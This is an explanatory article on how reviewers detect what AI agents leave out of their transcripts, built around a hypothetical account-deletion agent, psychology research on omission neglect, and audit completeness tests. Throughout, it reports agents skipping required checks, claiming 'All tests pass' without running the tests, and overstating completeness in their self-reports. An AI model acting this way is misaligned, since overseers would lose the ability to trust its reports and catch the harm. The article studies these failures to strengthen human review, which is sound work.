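# Detecting errors of omission when humans review AI agent transcripts

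## What counts as an omission in an agent's transcript

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing. It can read files, run commands, query a database or send an email, often for dozens of steps with nobody watching. The model decides what to do next, and a program called a harness or scaffold gives it instructions, executes the actions it requests (its tool calls) and returns the results. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and harness together as the agent, because the same model can perform differently in different harnesses. The harness also keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls, their results and its messages.

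An omission is something that a sound run would have done, considered, asked or reported, but that the run under review did not. For example, the agent may never have run a check, raised a risk or asked a question. Many of the faults reviewers look for are instead errors of commission, such as a wrong command or a false statement, which they can point to in the transcript. When the agent omits a step, no text marks its absence, and the transcript still reads smoothly.

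### The records that a run leaves

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of a coding agent's work. The stated plan is what the agent announces it will do, in prose or through a task-list tool. The log is the sequence of tool calls. The self-report is the closing message in which the agent tells the user what it did and what resulted. The harness, not the agent, writes the log as the calls happen, so a reader can use it to check the plan and the self-report.

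Transcripts usually record an agent's reasoning much less completely than its actions. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied (11.5%) contained a separate reasoning turn. The median length of those turns was 40 characters, which suggests they were summaries rather than the reasoning itself. A transcript can therefore include every action the agent took but show almost nothing of what it took into account.

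### An example: deleting inactive accounts

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete customer accounts that have been inactive for 24 months. The agent queries the database for accounts whose last web login was more than 24 months ago, deletes the 1,840 it finds, and runs a count to confirm that they are gone. It then reports that it has deleted 1,840 inactive accounts and verified the result. Every call succeeded, and the number in the message matches the log.

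Four issues are missing from the transcript. Some of those accounts may be under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve records because of a lawsuit. Some may have unspent balances, which the company owes to the customers. Customers who use only the mobile app never log in on the web, so the query counts them as inactive even if they placed an order yesterday. The company's procedure for bulk deletions also requires testing that a backup can be restored, and the agent never did this.

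### Omission as a difference between two sets

Let R be the set of things that a sound run should cover, and T the set of things that this run covered. The omissions are the items in R that are not in T:

omissions = R ∖ T

In the example, T contains selecting the accounts, deleting them and checking the count. R contains those three and at least four more.

*Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026) applies the same definition to video. Its system compares first-person footage of someone cooking with a numbered recipe, and computes omissions by subtracting the steps it detected from the steps in the recipe. A step counts as detected even if the cook botches it, which is a useful convention for transcripts too. The deletion agent's row count was a weak check, because it confirmed that 1,840 rows were gone but could not show that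 they were the right rows. The count still belongs in T, because a weak check is a different fault from a missing one.

Feldman and colleagues also note that an omitted step occupies no interval in the video, and that they can settle the list of omissions only when the recording ends, because the cook might still do the step. With agents, reviewers can settle some omissions earlier. A backup test after an irreversible deletion is worth very little, so some items in R have a deadline, typically the first action that nobody can undo. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) build such deadlines into their scoring in *Implicit Intelligence*. One of their sample criteria passes only if the agent checks the backup status before any call that deletes a file.

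Membership in T is also less clear-cut than the notation makes it look. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, includes a rubric that grades how well an agent covers the checks a user asked for, on a scale from 4 to 0. An agent that tests only the case where everything goes right scores 2, and one that verifies nothing but claims coverage scores 0.

The cooking system has a great advantage over anyone reviewing a transcript because it is given the recipe. A transcript gives the reviewer at most T, and may not give all of it, because logs are imperfect.

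*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tells its automated verifier that the absence of a tool call from the log proves only that the log contains no matching call. The deletion agent might have tested a backup inside a script whose name mentions neither testing nor backups, and a reviewer who searched for "backup" would find nothing.

The requirement an agent misses may not appear in its transcript. Suppose an agent is told to delete inactive accounts, some of which are under legal hold. If the instruction doesn't mention legal holds and the agent never considers them, nothing in the transcript shows that it missed them. A written specification reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a proposal for checking software that agents produce, distinguishes what stakeholders need from what the specification states. It acknowledges that verification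 alone cannot close that gap and leaves it to human approval.

R has to come from outside the run, from sources such as procedures, past incidents and people who know the domain. Other agents' behavior does not settle it. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, calls a requirement explicit if an auditor can quote a clause of the prompt that states it, and implicit otherwise. Where most models skip an implicit requirement, *TestJack* attributes the omission to the prompt and does not fail the agent. That is fair for scoring a benchmark but would be a poor way to review a deletion, because a legal hold binds the company even if most models forget it. *TestJack* also acknowledges that its "ambiguous" class can contain requirements that are clear but widely skipped.

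### Five cases with different remedies

The set difference lumps together situations that call for different responses from a reviewer.

| Case | In the account-deletion run | What can bring it to light |
|---|---|---|
| A required step skipped | No test that a backup restores, though the procedure demands one | Comparing the log with the written procedure |
| A consideration never raised | Legal holds, unspent balances, app-only customers | A list of what should be there, drawn up without looking at the transcript |
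| An alternative or source never tried | The app's own usage records; deactivating accounts before deleting them | Listing the available options and sources, or giving the task to a second agent |
| Something weighed but not written down | Whatever led the agent to choose web logins as its measure | Re-running the agent with one thing changed |
| Something done but not reported | The use of web logins, which the closing message does not mention | Reading the log beside the self-report, or asking the agent |

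Skipped steps are the easiest omissions to check mechanically, provided someone has written the steps down. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and planted single faults in otherwise correct runs. In one type of fault, the agent refunds a customer without the required eligibility check. The full-price refund is still the right amount and the closing message is identical to that of a correct run, so a reviewer who reads only the message can't see the fault. A simple program with eight rules caught all 50 of these faults. It caught none of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the customer's order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, because no rule specified the sequence of tool calls. Mohammadi then wrote a rule that did. It caught all 50, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. Rules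 that are too strict about sequence flag legitimate variation as omissions.

Scoring runs by their results hides the same faults. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct end state while violating a mandatory constraint. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports 11 instances in which an agent did arithmetic without the calculator tool its instructions required. The benchmark scored runs on the final database and the final message, so it could still mark such a run as correct.

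There may be no written rule that covers a consideration the agent never raised. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models from early 2026 on 205 scenarios with requirements that users expect but do not state. In one scenario, similar to the account deletion, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. The request implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this figure does not estimate how often agents overlook things in ordinary work. The results do show that capable models missed requirements that independent experts agreed were reasonable and discoverable.

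An agent can also raise a consideration and then drop it. *TestJack* points out that agents may recognise an implicit requirement and skip it anyway, because test-based rewards give no credit for untested behaviour and harnesses often include instructions to make minimal changes. In that case, the transcript may contain a sentence that a reader can find and dispute.

Sometimes an agent investigates the right question but stops looking too early. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) calls one such failure "incomplete option enumeration", where an agent commits to the first feasible option before listing the others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) includes a similar category, insufficient consideration of alternatives. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people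 review 102 failed runs of a web-browsing agent, and unfinished exploration and premature answers were among the frequent causes of failure. The reviewers marked the first consequential error in each run, under a definition that allows the error to be an omission, such as the point where the agent should have opened another page but didn't.

When an agent weighs something but doesn't write it down, the case is awkward because the work may be sound and only the record deficient. Models do act on information that their written reasoning never mentions. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that open-weight reasoning models acknowledged the hints that had influenced their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that all 15 models it tested were more likely to follow a preference without mentioning it when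 the cue came from a tool's output, which is where agents get much of their information. So if a transcript doesn't mention legal holds, that is decent evidence that the agent didn't check for them, since a check would normally need a tool call, but weaker evidence that they had no influence on its decision.

Work that the agent did but didn't report is the easiest omission to repair, because the evidence is in the log, but it can still do harm. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on Django, a web framework. The agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error for some users when they next connected from another device. It did not convey this in its progress reports, so a supervisor who read only those reports would have had no reason to ask about it.

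### How much of a run the self-report carries

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this last kind of omission at scale, in a September 2026 study of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The 5,851 sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. For each session they extracted the claims in the self-report and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. With L for the set of logged actions, their measure is:

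omission = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim in the self-report matches a}| / |L|

The value ranges from 0, when the self-report refers to every action, to 1, when it refers to none. The mean across the 5,115 sessions with usable records was 0.906, so a self-report referred to about one action in eleven on average.

Much of that number is due to the reports being short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median self-report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions cannot score below 0.93, even if the claims are honest and well chosen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. They also found that omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a high score is at most a weak warning sign.

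In their second test, they gave a model only the self-report and had it list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or executing, without adding plausible guesses. They scored the list against the log with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a list is both accurate and complete. The mean was 0.202. The same arithmetic applies here, since a list of four correct entries would score about 0.13 against a log of 59.

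One part of the study failed validation. When simple rules could not match a claim to the log, a language model decided whether the log supported it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of these verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder 36%, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the resulting estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. They argue that the omission figure still holds, since a lenient model can only err by counting too many actions as reported.

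The study measures actions the agent took but didn't report, so it doesn't cover considerations the agent never raised. Its reference set is the log, and the score leaves out anything the agent never did. If the deletion agent had described every query it ran, its omission score would have been 0, even though it never examined the legal holds.

Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring what a supervisor needs by asking questions about the state of the work instead of counting actions. On 4,799 questions across 37 coding tasks, a model that read the full record scored 92.7%, while the same model scored 52.0% when it read only the agent's reports. Trivial questions don't explain the gap, which was still about 36 points on questions that two other models had both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. When two people examined a sample of the lost information, the largest share (55% by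 one count, 59% by the other) was mentioned in the reports, but with too little detail to be useful. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked, so asking them is an easy remedy for unreported work, as long as the reviewer knows what to ask.

An omission in the work often leads to a false statement in the agent's self-report. One agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running them. The deletion agent's phrase "1,840 inactive accounts" is also false if some of the customers were using the app. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted to after users challenged them, the most common type overstated how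 complete the work was. But Yang and colleagues did not count a missing test as unfaithful unless the report claimed more than the records established, so an agent that skips a check without mentioning it would not be counted.

User complaints are an even less reliable guide to omissions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of 16,118 breakdowns between developers and agents. It counted a breakdown only when the developer objected in the conversation, so its data exclude failures that nobody noticed.

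### Measuring whether a reviewer notices

Four measures describe how well a reviewer, human or machine, finds such faults. The first two are the detection rate, which is the share of flawed transcripts that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound transcripts that the reviewer flags. The detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. In Mohammadi's experiment, one small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 of the correct ones.

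The other two measures compare each flawed item with a sound version that is identical except for the fault. The paired difference, which Mohammadi uses, is the flag rate on flawed runs minus the flag rate on the sound runs they came from, and 0 is chance. Four types of fault left the closing message unchanged, so a larger model that read only the customer's request and that message could not have seen them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the flawed runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the sound versions just as often, so its paired difference was exactly 0.

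The paired win rate suits reviewers who give scores. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, defines it as how often the flawed text scores below the matching text without the flaw, with ties counting as half. If a reviewer scores the flawed text lower in four pairs out of ten, ties on four and scores it higher in two, the win rate is 0.6. Guessing at random would give 0.5 on average. Fox and colleagues treat the paired win rate as a ceiling on what a reviewer could do, because in practice a reviewer sees only one text and has no matching version to compare it with.

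## How well people notice that something is missing

Psychologists studied how people judge incomplete lists long before agent transcripts existed. The best-known experiment concerns a car that will not start. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published it in *Fault Trees* (1978) and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

### The pruned fault tree

A fault tree sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. The tree in the experiment had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh, "All Other Problems", covered everything else.

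One group of college students saw the whole tree. A second group saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. Each student estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch on the page would account for. Every student read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

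Deleting a branch from a diagram does not make cars more reliable. A student who registers that ignition trouble is missing should therefore move its share into the last branch:

"other" on the pruned tree = "other" on the full tree + the shares of the removed branches

Students with the full tree gave 0.078 to "other" and 0.390 to the three branches that the second group never saw. The second group should therefore have given "other" 0.468. It gave only about 0.16, roughly double the first group's figure, so about a fifth of the 0.390 went to "other". Slovic and colleagues wrote that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind". The students spread the remaining four-fifths over the battery, fuel and engine problems they were shown.

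A second study replicated this. It also found, more importantly for reviewers, that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failure from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. The experimenters then repeated the task with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience and were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

An agent's self-report is like a pruned tree. The account-deletion agent reports that it deleted the accounts and checked that they were gone. A reviewer looking for problems will readily think of a faulty query or a deletion that failed halfway. Legal holds and unspent balances belong to "all other problems", and the experiment suggests that the reviewer will give that branch too little weight. The reviewer may also judge the whole run safer because few risks are visible.

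The comparison with transcript review is imperfect, because the students and mechanics were dividing up percentages and nobody asked them to name the missing branches. A mechanic asked what was missing from the tree would presumably have said "the ignition" within seconds. But that makes the result more worrying for reviewers, because people who had the knowledge did not use it when nothing on the page prompted them.

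### Omission neglect

Consumer researchers call the broader tendency omission neglect. It is insensitivity to missing or unknown features, and it leads people to form strong opinions on little evidence. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) describes two ways it can happen. People may treat the information they have as complete, or they may partly notice a gap and assume that the missing information resembles the rest, as when someone supposes that a beautiful product also performs well. A reviewer could easily make the second mistake with a transcript, by reasoning that an agent that checked its row count carefully must have checked the other things too.

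In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (2003), Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues tested why this happens. They gave each of 171 undergraduates 90 seconds to read one of two sets of four comments about a bicycle. One set covered its cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and the other covered its components, warranty, weight and ride. The experimenters then took the comments away and asked the students to name the features that matter most when judging a bicycle in general.

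The answer should not depend on which comments a student had read, but students listed an average of 2.25 features from the set they had seen and 1.23 from the set they had not. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues conclude that when people have no firm criteria, the information in front of them determines which criteria they use. The students' idea of what a bicycle review ought to cover had shifted towards the review they had just read (in the notation of the previous section, T had influenced R), which is a slightly different failure from overlooking a gap.

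Knowledge of bicycles helped, and the way it helped is instructive:

| Knowledge of bicycles | Students | Features listed from the set they read | Features listed from the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

All three groups mentioned the presented features about equally often. The knowledgeable students supplied more of the absent features than the other groups did, and for them the gap between presented and absent features was no longer statistically significant.

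Each student read comments that were all favourable, all middling or all unfavourable, though, and the experts' even-handedness came mostly from those who read unfavourable ones. Experts who read a favourable description listed 2.38 presented features and 1.25 absent ones, much like everyone else. This is weak evidence, because only 18 experts were spread over the three conditions. Still, agents' self-reports are usually favourable descriptions, and it would be unsurprising if even expert readers looked less carefully for omissions in them.

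Several things reduce omission neglect, including expertise and comparison. In a second experiment, 83 students read about a compact car described by its price and three good features. Some of them also read about a second car, described by its price and the six good features that the first description left out. These students gave less weight to the first car's known features and judged it less extremely. In a third experiment, people who thought about their criteria before seeing the product also showed less omission neglect.

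A direct warning that information is missing works too, but whoever gives the warning must already know about the gap. A good mood also seems to help, though review procedures probably won't make use of this. In the first of four experiments in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, 39 students rated a pen from an incomplete description. Those who had first done a cheerful word-association task were 1.2 points less keen to buy it on a seven-point scale.

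### Absence as a signal

People are slow to learn that the absence of something matters, even when that is what they need to learn. Animal researchers had found that pigeons tell two displays apart more readily when the distinguishing mark is on the display that earns food than when it is on the other one. Newman, Wolff and Hearst showed in 1980 that adult humans show the same pattern, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. For example, if two sets of cards differ only in that one set has a star, people learn "the cards with a star are the good ones" more easily than "the cards without a star are the good ones", although both rules carry the same information.

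If the effect carries over to review work, reviewers may learn poorly from experience alone. A reviewer who sees many deletions go wrong has to discover that the bad runs were the ones without a backup test. They would learn much faster if the bad runs contained some visibly odd command instead.

### People checking a computer-use agent

None of those participants was reviewing a machine's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research in which people reviewed the work of an AI agent, Magentic-UI. The agent operates a web browser, runs code and handles files while its interface displays a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

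In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them arrived at the correct answer.

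Few participants noticed the other gaps in the aquarium task. Three noticed that ticket prices varied by day. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so their count of ten wrong out of twelve is lenient.

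Another task asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe website. Five of ten attempts were wrong, and in most of those the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible on the screen. Only one attempt produced exactly the right list. One participant saw that a recipe was missing and decided that five out of six was good enough.

These failure rates are for the human and the agent together, so a participant who spotted the guessed ticket price but couldn't fix it counts the same as one who never saw it. How participants checked the agent's work is more informative. Many looked only at the final answer, or opened the record of actions only if the answer seemed odd. That is a sensible way to save effort when errors look odd, but a plausible total for an aquarium trip doesn't look odd, and neither does a tidy list of recipes with one missing.

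Some participants had doubts but did not pursue them. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said this defeated the purpose, but trusted the result anyway.

#### Three ways of displaying a run

For the second study, the researchers built three displays to make checking easier. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The Citation display gave the answer and a written justification, with underlined phrases that linked to screenshots. The Specification, which was not chronological, listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions the agent had made. The full record was available beside all three.

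Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the answer was correct. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one. The study reports percentages, and the counts below follow from them:

| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 427 seconds |
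| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 542 seconds |

The Specification did best on both kinds of answer, so its lead did not come from people simply rejecting more answers. But only six verdicts separate the best display from the worst. A standard 95% interval runs from about 22% to 59% for the Flowchart and from about 45% to 81% for the Specification. These intervals are too narrow because they treat two verdicts from one person as independent. Each display also had its own tasks, which may have differed in difficulty. People spent longer with the Specification and went back to the full record more often (eight times, against four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation display), so part of the benefit may have come from reading more.

 

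Participants' explanations of their mistakes are stronger evidence. Those who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the overall process "looks quite reasonable" and that they might have followed a similar one. Another believed the result because the steps seemed logical. The Flowchart, which shows little besides the process, had the lowest score on wrong answers.

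One would expect this if omissions are a large part of the problem. When a step is missing, the remaining steps still form a sequence, and each can be sensible. The deletion agent's run is reasonable in this way, since it queried, deleted and then counted.

Visible evidence reassured people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". This participant had a list to check the answer against, but it contained only the criteria that came to mind while reading. Another participant complained that an agent's citations keep readers on the agent's own path, so checking them never leads to a source the agent didn't use.

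Seeing the agent's steps could also make an omission easy to notice, but only for readers who already knew that the missing step was needed. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never opened the individual reviews to check whether the reviewer had a child.

#### What the lists of requirements and assumptions did

Participants especially liked the assumptions, because each one pointed to an option the agent had not taken. Two participants used them to find errors. One participant ranked the Specification first because it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find, while the others conveyed more confidence than the run justified. Several people wanted to know more about why information was missing, since an agent that looked and found nothing calls for a different response than one that found something contradicting the requirement.

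The third study combined these ideas in one display. It marked each requirement with a green tick if met, a yellow question mark if unknown and a red cross if contradicted, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant passage or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI record. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

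Overall, reviewers gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 (72.92%) with the ordinary record and 37 out of 48 (77.08%) with the new display. The effect size (Hedges' g, the difference in standard deviations) was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain.

The published percentages and average confidence ratings are also consistent with participants recognising 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, the ordinary record and the new one. In that breakdown, the two extra correct verdicts came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two out of 24 correct answers to none. Participants did find errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

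When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was higher with the new display (4.82) than with the ordinary record (3.64). The effect is large (0.85), but its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and each average is based on 11 verdicts. Average confidence in correctly accepted answers fell from 5.05 with the ordinary record to 4.71 with the new display. Participants using the ordinary record were therefore less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. That difference disappeared with the new display, so a supervisor could no longer have used a reviewer's doubts to decide which runs to check again.

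The green ticks are a likely cause, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly treated as met still got a tick. One participant concluded that the results were correct because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere in the run.

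The null result warrants caution. Participants had a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the two displays. Several said they would never do that in ordinary life. Every participant felt that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and one said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

### Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages

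The evidence so far suggests that people are especially bad at noticing what is missing, but a 2025 study of physicians by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* complicates this. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, some of which were false statements and others harmful omissions.

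The physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. They caught the omissions about as often as the other errors. Fox and colleagues, who collected the published figures on human detection, put both rates at about a quarter to a third. The summary figures are consistent with this. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flawed draft, and the average was just over 13, so no draft can have been much harder than the others.

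With only four drafts, one unusually obvious omission could hide a real difference. The study also measured whether physicians' edits removed the error, so it counted physicians who noticed a gap but thought it harmless as having missed it.

Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

### Are absences harder, or is review just poor?

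The laboratory experiments and the physician study measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The fault-tree and bicycle experiments show that people give too little weight to what is absent, but they can't show that absences are harder to catch than other errors, because they have no matching condition in which people look for false statements. The Microsoft studies did not score omissions separately. Of the human studies here, only the physician study directly compares how well people catch omissions and other errors, and it found no gap.

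One explanation is that the physicians were skimming. A reader who trusts a draft and barely examines it will miss false statements and omissions at about the same rate, and a difference would appear only among people who read carefully enough to catch most of the false statements. Another is that the physicians, like the more even-handed bicycle experts, had the expertise to know what should be there, in this case what a reply to a patient must contain. The study can't separate these explanations. The evidence is clearer for language models, because those that Fox and colleagues tested as judges of clinical notes were far better at catching added or altered content than omissions.

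The safest conclusion is that people are poor at reviewing plausible AI output in general. Based on the laboratory work, they are probably even worse at noticing when something is missing, but how much worse is uncertain.

Even if omissions are no harder to notice than other errors, they can make up most of the errors reviewers miss because there are more of them. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested two commercial products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Researchers and medical residents acted out scripts based on 11 real consultations, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the notes. Omissions made up 55 of one product's 66 errors (83%) and 33 of the other's 61 (54%). Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of errors across three published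 audits, including this one.

If a reviewer catches 30% of every kind of error in those 44 notes, omissions will make up about 69% of the remaining errors, the same share as before the review.

People also leave facts out when they write records. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultations they described. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in one collection 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some of these omissions are not faults, because a concise note can leave things out for good reasons.

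### What a source document and expertise change

Biro and colleagues suspect that omissions are the hardest errors for a clinician to spot, because noticing a missing symptom means remembering the consultation, perhaps several patients later, while an invented symptom is there on the page to be checked. *For the record*, a review of such products, makes the same point and also reports that clinician review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This suggests people can review well in some conditions, although a garbled word in a transcribed note is presumably easier to see than a fact that was left out.

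Reviewers with a source document can compare instead of relying on memory, but they still miss many omissions. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source beside them found only 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for words missing from reports, where the damaged sentence gives a clue. They caught 61.8% on average, and individual readers ranged from 42% to 92%. These tasks are too different from the physician study for a strict comparison, but the order of the results makes sense, because people do better when something on the page hints at the gap.

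Expertise helps people notice omissions only some of the time. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still adjusted too little for missing branches. The bicycle experts were roughly even-handed, and the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts.

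The most likely explanation for these differing results is that experts have the relevant knowledge but don't always recall it. Every mechanic in the experiment knew that ignitions fail, but nothing prompted them to think of it because the diagram had already organised the problem for them. This would also explain why setting out criteria beforehand helped in the consumer experiments, since it makes people search their memories before a description can narrow the search.

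Reviewers of agent runs have a disadvantage that the clinicians did not. A consultation contains every fact that the note should have recorded, so a careful reader could find every omission by comparing the two. Comparing an agent's report with its log can reveal only work that the agent did but didn't report. For example, neither the deletion agent's log nor the company's procedure mentions customers who use only the app, and a reviewer who knows that such customers exist may not think of them after reading three orderly steps that all succeeded.

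## Listing what should be there before reading the transcript

A reviewer who starts with the transcript has to notice a gap while reading steps that all make sense. It is easier to decide beforehand what a sound run should cover and then look for each item:

1. Read the task and learn about its setting, including which systems the agent can change and which actions nobody can undo. Leave the transcript and the self-report closed.
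2. Write the reference list, one item per line. If an item has a deadline, such as the first deletion, write that down too.
3. Turn each item into a closed check, which is a question about one named item with three possible answers: present, absent or unclear.
4. Answer each check from the log, and cite the tool call behind every "present".
5. Read the transcript again for faults that the list doesn't cover.

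A specific question, such as "Did the agent query the legal-hold register before the first deletion?", gives a reader something to search for, unlike "Did the agent overlook anything?" If the search finds no such query, that is evidence that the agent skipped the check.

The list must come first because reading a transcript changes what the reader expects, just as the bicycle comments shifted the students' criteria. Someone who wrote the list after reading the deletion run would probably include selecting the accounts, deleting them and counting the rows, and the run would pass every check. Reviewers can guard against this by saving the list before they open the transcript, or by having a colleague write it. They can add items later if they mark them as additions.

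### Requirements and policies

The reviewer can start with the instruction and the organisation's written rules, copying out every obligation that applies to the task and the clause it comes from. For the account deletion, this gives only the backup test. These items are the hardest to dispute, but they include only what somebody thought to write down.

### The auditor's completeness test

Financial auditors have a standard way to look for missing records. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, describes two tests of a company's sales. To test whether recorded sales occurred, the auditor picks entries in the ledger and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor picks customer orders and traces them forward to the ledger, because a sale that nobody recorded can't turn up in a sample drawn from the ledger.

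Comparing an agent's self-report with its log resembles the test of occurrence because it starts from the agent's claims. A test of completeness would instead start from something the agent did not produce.

PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, guidance from the US audit regulator, explains why completeness needs its own evidence. The auditor tests the other four kinds of claim in a financial statement by considering what the statement includes, but must test completeness by considering what it wrongly excludes. Management's written assurance that nothing is missing is not sufficient evidence, even combined with the auditor's view of the company's internal controls. The guidance dates from 1986 and no longer applies to fiscal years from December 2010 onwards, but its reasoning is also relevant to an agent that reports having checked everything.

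The guidance recommends testing "related populations", meaning other records that should correspond to the accounts. A McGraw Hill textbook gives examples for unpaid bills. The auditor examines purchase orders and delivery reports that match no recorded bill, compares suppliers' monthly statements with the company's books, and contacts suppliers, including those with a small or zero balance, because an unrecorded debt makes the balance look smaller than it is.

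For the deletion task, the related populations are the legal department's register of holds, the finance team's ledger of customer balances and the app's usage records. For each source, the reviewer can look in the log for a query to it and look for its entries among the 1,840 deleted accounts. The second check is stronger because it shows whether the omission did any damage. For example, the reviewer could take 50 customers who ordered through the app last month and search for them among the deletions. The sample must not come from the web-login table, because the agent relied on that table.

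Even professionals neglect this test. In a review of audit quality, ACCA describes completeness as a common issue that it had flagged before and that remained significant.

### Guide words from process safety

Engineers who review a chemical plant have a similar difficulty, because the design shows how the plant should work, not how it might fail. Many use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for which IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the international guide. The method gives them prompts that help them think of possible failures.

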